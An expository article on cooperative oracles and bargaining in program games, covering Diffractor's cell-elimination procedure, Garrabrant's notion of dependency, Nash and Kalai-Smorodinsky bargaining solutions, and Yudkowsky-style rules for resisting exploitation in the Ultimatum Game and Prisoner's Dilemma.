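Theorem 1 does not show how to find a cooperative oracle. The algorithm that approximates a reflective oracle does not use utilities. Wyeth and colleagues say the computability of reflective oracles needs more research.

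Diffractor's *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure by which players in a single finite game could together reach an efficient outcome. The idea had circulated earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation. Unlike players who leave the choice to a cooperative oracle, these players may revise their strategies along the way, but each strategy must still be a Kakutani map.

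1. Divide the set of outcomes into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by their own payoff at the centre of each cell. If the centre of one cell is a Pareto improvement on the centre of another, every player must rank it higher.
2. In each round, assign the cells that players have already ruled out to players at random. Each player must choose a strategy that rules out all the cells assigned to them.
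3. A player may also rule out further cells, but only in order, starting with the one they like least.
4. Repeat until one cell is left.

The centre of the last cell is Pareto-efficient among the cell centres. If the centre of another cell were a Pareto improvement on it, everyone would rank that other cell higher, so nobody could have ruled that cell out while the last cell remained.

The procedure also never gets stuck. If at least two cells are left, they differ in some player's strategy. Diffractor proves that, with a suitable assignment, some player can rule out their least favourite cell by always shifting their own strategy towards another remaining cell. Since the assignments are random, a suitable one eventually comes up.

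A commenter found that an outcome can be efficient among the cell centres but very inefficient in the actual game. Suppose the centre of one cell gives three players 2, 2 and 3, and the centre of another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The first is efficient among the centres because player 3 would get slightly less at the second. But next to the second centre there may be an outcome with payoffs of 100, 100 and 3, which is far better than the first for two players and no worse for the third. Smaller cells reduce the error in each payoff, but this problem can occur at any cell size.

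Diffractor accepted the objection and proposed a weaker goal, that no other outcome should be better for every player by more than some small amount. This goal is less sensitive to small errors and removes the need for the special rule about Pareto improvements in step 1. But it still allows the outcome with payoffs of 2, 2 and 3, since player 3 gains nothing from the alternative.

### Small dependencies and useless questions

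Garrabrant's definition counts any dependency, so the jailer's problem returns even if player 3 has only a tiny influence on the prisoners. Suppose player 3's utility is still the negative of the prisoners' total, but player 3 must now give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one prisoner and chooses which. Each prisoner's utility then depends on player 3, so all three players form a single group. No outcome can be better for one player without being worse for another, so every x from 0 to 1 is again a stratified optimum.

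A commenter raised this objection under the third post. Garrabrant agreed and thought the most interesting direction for further work was to look for a better notion of dependency, but said that he and his colleagues had not found one.

A reader suggested measuring how strongly player i depends on player j by the difference between the highest and lowest utility that player j's actions can give player i. Prisoner 2 can change prisoner 1's utility by 2, while player 3 can change it by only 10⁻¹⁰, so one could ignore dependencies below some cut-off. But the existence proof fixes the strategies of one group at a time, which works only if later groups have no effect at all on earlier ones. Small effects can also add up, since 10¹⁰ players like player 3 could together change a prisoner's utility by 1.

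Another suggestion was to drop dependency and require that no coalition of players can make all its members better off whatever the others do. This would help the prisoners, who can guarantee themselves at least 1 each by cooperating, regardless of what player 3 does. Another commenter noted that this requirement is essentially the core, an established concept in game theory. But some games have an empty core. For example, if three people divide a dollar by majority vote, then whatever the division, some two of them can outvote the third and take more for themselves.

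The definition for oracles has another weakness, because it treats a program as dependent on anything it can query the oracle about, even if the answers don't affect what the program does. Garrabrant himself called this notion of dependency clunky. If prisoner 1's program queries the oracle about the jailer and ignores the answer, prisoner 1 still counts as depending on the jailer. The jailer's interests then have the same standing as the prisoners', and every x is again a stratified optimum.

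A program can also hide its dependency on another program by running that program's code instead of querying the oracle about it, making only the queries that come up in the code. Diffractor conceded this, but pointed out that programs that query the oracle about each other in a circle cannot eliminate all their queries this way, because they would keep running each other's code forever.

The best-response agents in their original form hide a dependency in this way. Hunter 1 queries the oracle about the comparison machine E₁, which runs hunter 2's code, and that code queries the oracle about E₂. The machines E₁ and E₂ therefore depend on each other but not on the hunters, so they form an earlier group. Suppose a comment in each machine assigned it a higher utility for returning 0. The machines return 1 with probability 1/8 if the hunters hunt hare and 5/8 if they hunt stag, so a strong cooperative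 oracle would make both hunters hunt hare without taking their own payoffs into account.

Garrabrant mentions the alternative of looking at the functions that programs compute, instead of their code, and checking which inputs affect the output. He planned a fifth post on such alternatives, but ended the series because a co-author was turning it into a formal paper. When a reader asked years later whether the paper existed, he referred them to Diffractor's post and said he did not intend to return to the subject. No formal paper on cooperative oracles or agreed replacement for his notion of dependency seems to have appeared since.

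## Which efficient outcome is chosen, and who gains from it?

A game can have several efficient outcomes even under a cooperative oracle, and players often prefer different ones. Choosing among them is a bargaining problem, and the people who write the programs have a reason to influence the result.

### Efficiency leaves a choice

Diffractor gives the example of two players deciding how to spend an evening. Player 1 would rather see a film, and player 2 would rather play a board game at home. Both would like to be together, and seeing the film is worth something even alone. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

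| | Player 2 sees the film | Player 2 stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sees the film | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 stays at home | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |

Each program queries the oracle to find which action the other player is more likely to take, then takes the same action. When the other player's probability is near 1/2, the program's own probability changes quickly but continuously. Three outcomes are consistent: both see the film, both stay at home, or each tosses a fair coin. Tossing coins gives each player an average payoff of 1.5, so only the first two outcomes are efficient.

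The corollary to Diffractor's Theorem 2 implies that every efficient outcome that such programs allow is played under some strong cooperative oracle. Under one of these oracles, both players go to the film, and under another, both stay home. The players end up together because they share an oracle, and that oracle determines who gets 3 and who gets 2.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, efficiency rules out none of the possible outcomes. Player 1 objects only if player 2 gets more, so it accepts any outcome with p ≤ q, where p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 2 always cooperates, so q = 1 and p can take any value. Player 1 gets 2 − p and player 2 gets 2p − 1. Lowering p helps player 1 and hurts player 2, so every p is efficient, from full cooperation (1 each) to complete exploitation (2 and −1). A strict matching program in player 1's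 place would have to cooperate, because it accepts only p = q.

A commenter suggested reapplying the players' ideas of fairness to only the efficient outcomes, and repeating this until nothing changed. Garrabrant replied that players can rule out outcomes through their own actions only because the original set contains every combination of strategies. The set of efficient outcomes usually lacks this structure. In the film game, for example, neither player alone can move from one efficient outcome to the other. In Garrabrant's example, repetition would change nothing, because both players already accept every remaining outcome.

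### Bargaining solutions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes a bargaining problem by the payoffs that two players can reach by agreement and the payoffs they get without one. The set of possible agreements is compact, and convex because the players can agree to a lottery. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states Nash's conditions for a solution as four axioms. Payoffs here are gains over having no agreement.

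1. **Scale:** multiplying a player's utilities by a positive number does not change which agreement the solution selects.
2. **Irrelevant alternatives:** if the solution selects an agreement from a large set, it also selects it from any smaller set that contains it.
3. **Symmetry:** if swapping the players' gains leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, both players gain the same amount.
4. **Efficiency:** no other agreement is better for both players.

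The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to maximise the product of the two players' gains. To see why, we can rescale the utilities so that the agreement that maximises this product gives each player a gain of 1. No possible pair of gains then adds up to more than 2, because mixing in a small chance of such a pair would raise the product above 1. The set of possible gains therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. Symmetry and efficiency select gains of 1 and 1 from the square, and the second axiom requires the same choice from the original set.

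Roth proves that one can replace efficiency with the requirement that both players gain something. Suppose the solution selected an inefficient agreement. We first add every pair of gains that is no better for either player than an available one, then shrink the players' utility scales until some better agreement lands where the selected one was. The shrunken set lies inside the old one and still contains the selected point, so by the second axiom the solution must still select that point. But by the first axiom the selected point should have shrunk with the scales, which is a contradiction.

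Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, prove that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution. Theirs gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could hope for. In the film game, the choice between the two solutions matters, and so do the payoffs without an agreement:

| Payoffs without an agreement | Nash's solution | Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution |
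|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0, if each does what they like best | always see the film | see the film with probability 3/5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5, the most each can guarantee | toss a fair coin | toss a fair coin |

In the first row, player 1 loses less if the players fail to agree, and both solutions favour player 1. If the players see the film together with probability f and otherwise stay at home together, their gains are 1 + f and 3 − f, and the product of these gains is highest at f = 1.

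A bargaining solution could therefore serve as an extra rule for choosing a cooperative oracle. For a finite group of players who ask only about each other, one could pick the allowed outcome with the largest product of gains. Such an outcome exists because the set of allowed outcomes is compact, and it is efficient if every player gains from it.

However, the rule needs a disagreement point, and a reflective oracle does not supply one, because it always leads the players to some outcome. The set of payoffs that the programs allow also may not be convex. In the second row of the table, the two efficient outcomes have equal products, and only a lottery between them treats the players equally. A correlated oracle can implement this lottery with a single coin toss shared by both players, but an ordinary reflective oracle cannot.

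### Players who disagree about what is fair

Two designers may prefer different bargaining solutions. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a way for the designers' programs to reach a deal without rewarding excessive demands. Garrabrant's fair sets formalise and generalise this idea.

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets a total of 12 from mutual cooperation and 8 from mutual defection. Suppose player 2 offers to cooperate in three rounds if player 1 cooperates in all four. Player 1 would then get 9 and player 2 would get 14. Player 1 would gain by accepting, since 9 is more than the 8 from mutual defection. But Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse, because if it would accept, others who can read its code would offer it only this bargain.

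Suppose player 2 sincerely believes that 11 for player 1 and 13 for player 2 would be fair. Player 1 can still accept less than 12, provided that player 2 also gets less than the 12 that player 1 considers fair. Yudkowsky gives 10 for player 1 and 11 for player 2 as a possible compromise, in which player 2 gains nothing from having a more favourable idea of fairness.

To find such a compromise, each player lists outcomes that are increasingly bad for both, starting with the one they consider fair. A simple version uses a number k between 0 and 1. For every unit by which a player falls short of their own fair payoff, they lower the most they will let the other player have by k:

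u₂ ≤ 12 − k(12 − u₁) and u₁ ≤ 11 − k(13 − u₂).

The best outcome that satisfies both conditions is

u₁ = 12 − 1/(1 − k) and u₂ = 12 − k/(1 − k).

With k = 1/2 this gives 10 and 11, as in Yudkowsky's example. With k = 0.1 it gives about 10.9 and 11.9, so the players lose less from the disagreement, but player 2 also loses less by asking for too much. With k = 3/4, player 1 gets only 8, the same as from mutual defection. In the one-shot game, the greedy players who each wanted 1.1 and got 23/30 used the same kind of rule with k = 0.1.

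Stuart Armstrong suggested what amounts to setting k to 0, so that each player gets what the other considers their fair share. Players 1 and 2 then get 11 and 12, which is better for both than any positive k. A commenter objected that player 2 would get 12 whether or not player 1 got anything, and so would have no reason to let player 1 have 11. Even a slight dislike of player 1, or a small error, could make player 2 withhold it, whereas any positive k gives player 2 a reason not to withhold it.

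### Rejecting low offers in the Ultimatum Game

Diffractor applies the same idea to an ultimatum game over $100. The responder considers an even split fair, and rejects an offer of x dollars below 50 with probability

y(50 − x)/(100 − x),

where y is a number from 1 to 2. (A larger y would give a probability above 1 for an offer of nothing.) The proposer's expected payoff is then

(100 − x) − y(50 − x) = 50 − (y − 1)(50 − x).

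At y = 1, the proposer expects $50 from any offer up to $50, so they are indifferent between an even split and a low offer. If y is above 1, each dollar the proposer takes off the offer costs them y − 1 dollars on average. At y = 2, the proposer expects as much as they offer.

| Offer to the responder | Rejected at y = 1 | Expected payoffs at y = 1 | Rejected at y = 2 | Expected payoffs at y = 2 |
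|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | never | $50, $50 | never | $50, $50 |
| $40 | 1 time in 6 | $50, $33.33 | 1 time in 3 | $40, $26.67 |
| $30 | 2 times in 7 | $50, $21.43 | 4 times in 7 | $30, $12.86 |

Each pair of payoffs lists the proposer's first. If the proposer sincerely thinks a 60 to 40 split is fair, the disagreement costs the two players a total of $16.67 at y = 1. A responder who insisted on an even split would have rejected the offer every time, leaving both with nothing.

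The online article *Ultimatum Game* gives a similar rule by Yudkowsky for dividing $10. The responder accepts an offer of q dollars below 5 with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. Because the exponent is above 1, the proposer loses slightly on average by offering less than $5. People seem to punish low offers much more harshly. *Ultimatum Game* estimates from experiments that the proposer's average payoff falls by about 80 cents for each dollar taken off the offer, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8.

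None of these rules determines what is fair. Diffractor names the Nash bargaining solution as a candidate, but knows of no algorithm that would naturally arrive at it.

### Ruling out outcomes in turn

In *Distributed Cooperation*, players rule out cells of outcomes until one is left, without first having to agree on a fair outcome. In the film game, for example, splitting each player's probability of seeing the film at 1/2 makes four cells, with each player's probability at 1/4 or 3/4 in the centre of each.

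| Cell | Player 1's payoff at the centre | Player 2's payoff at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Both mostly see the film | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both mostly stay at home | 1.5 | 2 |
| Player 1 mostly sees the film, player 2 mostly stays at home | 1.5 | 1 |
| Player 1 mostly stays at home, player 2 mostly sees the film | 1 | 1.5 |

Player 1 likes the fourth cell least. The second and third cells are equally good for player 1, but the second is better for player 2, so by the rule about Pareto improvements player 1 must rank the second above the third. Player 2 likes the third cell least, and must similarly rank the first above the fourth. In the first round, the players can therefore rule out the third and fourth cells. Player 1 would then like to rule out the second cell, and player 2 would like to rule out the first.

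The next step depends on which player is randomly made responsible for keeping each discarded cell ruled out. Suppose player 1 is responsible for the third cell. Player 2 mostly stays at home in both the second and third cells, so if player 1 ruled out both, player 1 would have no acceptable response to player 2 mostly staying at home. A Kakutani map does not allow this, so player 1 cannot rule out the second cell. Player 2 can rule out the first, and the players mostly stay at home.

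If player 2 is responsible for the third cell instead, then for the same reason player 2 cannot rule out the first cell, and player 1 gets the film. The random assignment of responsibilities therefore determines who gains in this example, although Diffractor writes that these responsibilities are no real burden because nobody could have played the discarded cells anyway.

The proof that the procedure never gets stuck relies on a suitable assignment, which Diffractor constructs as follows:

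1. Take the last player's least favourite remaining cell. Look for another remaining cell that has a different range of strategies for that player, and use it as a backup.
2. Make the last player responsible for every discarded cell in which their own range differs from the backup's. Among the other discarded cells, give the player before them those in which that player's range differs from the backup's, and so on.
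3. Each player shifts their own strategy towards the backup whenever an outcome is in or near one of their cells. The last player can rule out their least favourite cell in the same way.
4. If all the remaining cells have the same range for the last player, start with the player before them instead. Two different cells must differ for at least one player, so this search succeeds.

The weaker goal that Diffractor proposed in reply to the objection about cell centres allows a small margin of error. Diffractor argued that without this margin, the goal differs from Pareto efficiency only if some player's payoffs are exactly equal. With the margin, a near-tie is enough to make them differ. In the earlier example with payoffs of 2, 2 and 3, two players each lose 98 as a result.

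The weaker goal allows the rule about Pareto improvements to be dropped, which can change who gains. Without that rule, player 1 could rank the second cell below the third and rule out both cells in which player 1 mostly stays at home. Player 2 has no similar option, because player 1's range is the same in the first and third cells. Player 1 could therefore secure the film in the first round.

### What would a designer submit?

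Suppose that designers know how the oracle will be chosen before they write their programs. In the film game, suppose the rule is a fair coin toss between the efficient outcomes, made using a correlated oracle. If the two programs follow each other, each player gets 2.5 on average. But a designer can instead submit a program that always takes its own player's favourite action.

| | Player 2's program follows player 1 | Player 2's program always stays at home |
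|---|---|---|
| Player 1's program follows player 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |
| Player 1's program always sees the film | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |

The designers play a form of Chicken. Each gains by submitting a stubborn program if the other doesn't, but both lose if both do. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1's designer is stubborn with probability 1/5 and player 2's with probability 1/3. The players then spend the evening apart with probability 1/15, and their expected payoffs are about 2.33 and 2.4 respectively, instead of 2.5 each. A rule that always picked the film or always picked the board game would not help, because the designer who disliked the result could still gain by being stubborn.

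A cooperative oracle cannot prevent a bad outcome when both programs are stubborn, because the programs then allow only that outcome. The same happens in the Ultimatum Game if the proposer's program always offers $10 out of $100 and the responder's rejects anything below $90. Both get nothing, although the responder's program would have earned $90 against a proposer who simply chose the best response.

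A designer can also gain by giving a program a false utility function. Suppose the players in the film game use Nash's solution, with payoffs of 1 and 0 if there is no agreement. If both utility functions are accurate, the players always see the film. If player 2's program assigns a utility of 0 to seeing the film together, the players' apparent gains are 1 + f and 3(1 − f), where f is the probability of seeing the film. The product of these gains is highest at f = 0, so the players always stay at home and player 2 gets 3 instead of 2. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can be efficient and also give agents no incentive to lie about their utilities. Yudkowsky's rule for low offers was a response to this result, and gives up a little efficiency to discourage lying.

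How harshly a program should penalize excessive demands depends on which agents it is likely to meet. In a comment on his proposal, Yudkowsky imagines agents who each state a region of acceptable bargains, and a procedure then picks an efficient point in the overlap. A cooperative oracle does something similar with fair sets. Yudkowsky argues that the penalties must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents do not make it worthwhile for everyone else to demand more.

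For example, suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma most programs object only if the other player gets more, and the rest always cooperate. The oracle picks the allowed outcome with the largest product of gains over mutual defection.

| Player 1's program | Player 1's payoff against a program that objects only to getting less | Player 1's payoff against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
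| Objects only to getting less | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy, considers 1.1 and 0.8 fair | 23/30 | 1.1 |

The greedy program earns more on average only if over 70% of the opponents are unconditional cooperators.

A few generous responders can be enough to encourage low offers in the Ultimatum Game. *Ultimatum Game* considers responders who accept $3 out of $10 with probability 0.7, which leaves the proposer with $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts this offer with probability 0.9, a proposer does better by offering $3 than $5. Under Diffractor's harsher rule, with y = 2, the proposer would average only $3 from a responder who follows it, and about 61% of responders would have to be generous before the low offer became the better choice. But players also lose more under the harsher rule when they honestly disagree.

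Diffractor designed a program for Chicken that cooperates with a copy of itself but exploits more accommodating opponents. It goes straight with the same probability as its opponent, except that it always goes straight if the opponent swerves with probability above 5/6. When both drivers swerve with probability w, each has an expected payoff of 5w − 3w², which is highest at w = 5/6. A cooperative oracle therefore gives two copies 25/12 each, slightly more than the 2 they would get in the mixed equilibrium. Against a best-response agent, the program goes straight and gets 3, while the agent swerves and gets 2. The program crashes against a driver who always goes straight, which discourages designers from submitting one.

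This kind of deterrence works only if the other designer takes it into account. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that someone who commits to a fair demand doesn't adjust it to the other side's demand, to avoid exploitation. The other side may reason the same way and commit to an unfair demand. A player might also refuse to join Yudkowsky's procedure. If the procedure makes disagreement less harmful, the other player may demand more than they would otherwise risk.

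Programs that can read each other's code may still be able to limit the loss from failing to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes renegotiation programs, which first work out what would happen if each player used a default program. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, they play it, and otherwise they use their defaults. In the film game, two stubborn programs could avoid spending the evening apart by naming the same improvement. If one named the film and the other the board game, they would still spend the evening apart.

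Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, explain how to avoid the worst results of such a mismatch. Their modification to the players' programs guarantees each player at least the payoff from the efficient outcome that player likes least. In the film game, this is 2 for each player. They show that each player has a reason to adopt the modification alone, provided that the players commit simultaneously, can verify each other's commitments, and don't expect the modification to make others bargain more aggressively. But when the players divide a fixed sum and either could end up with all of it, the guarantee is zero, because the efficient outcome each player likes least gives them nothing.
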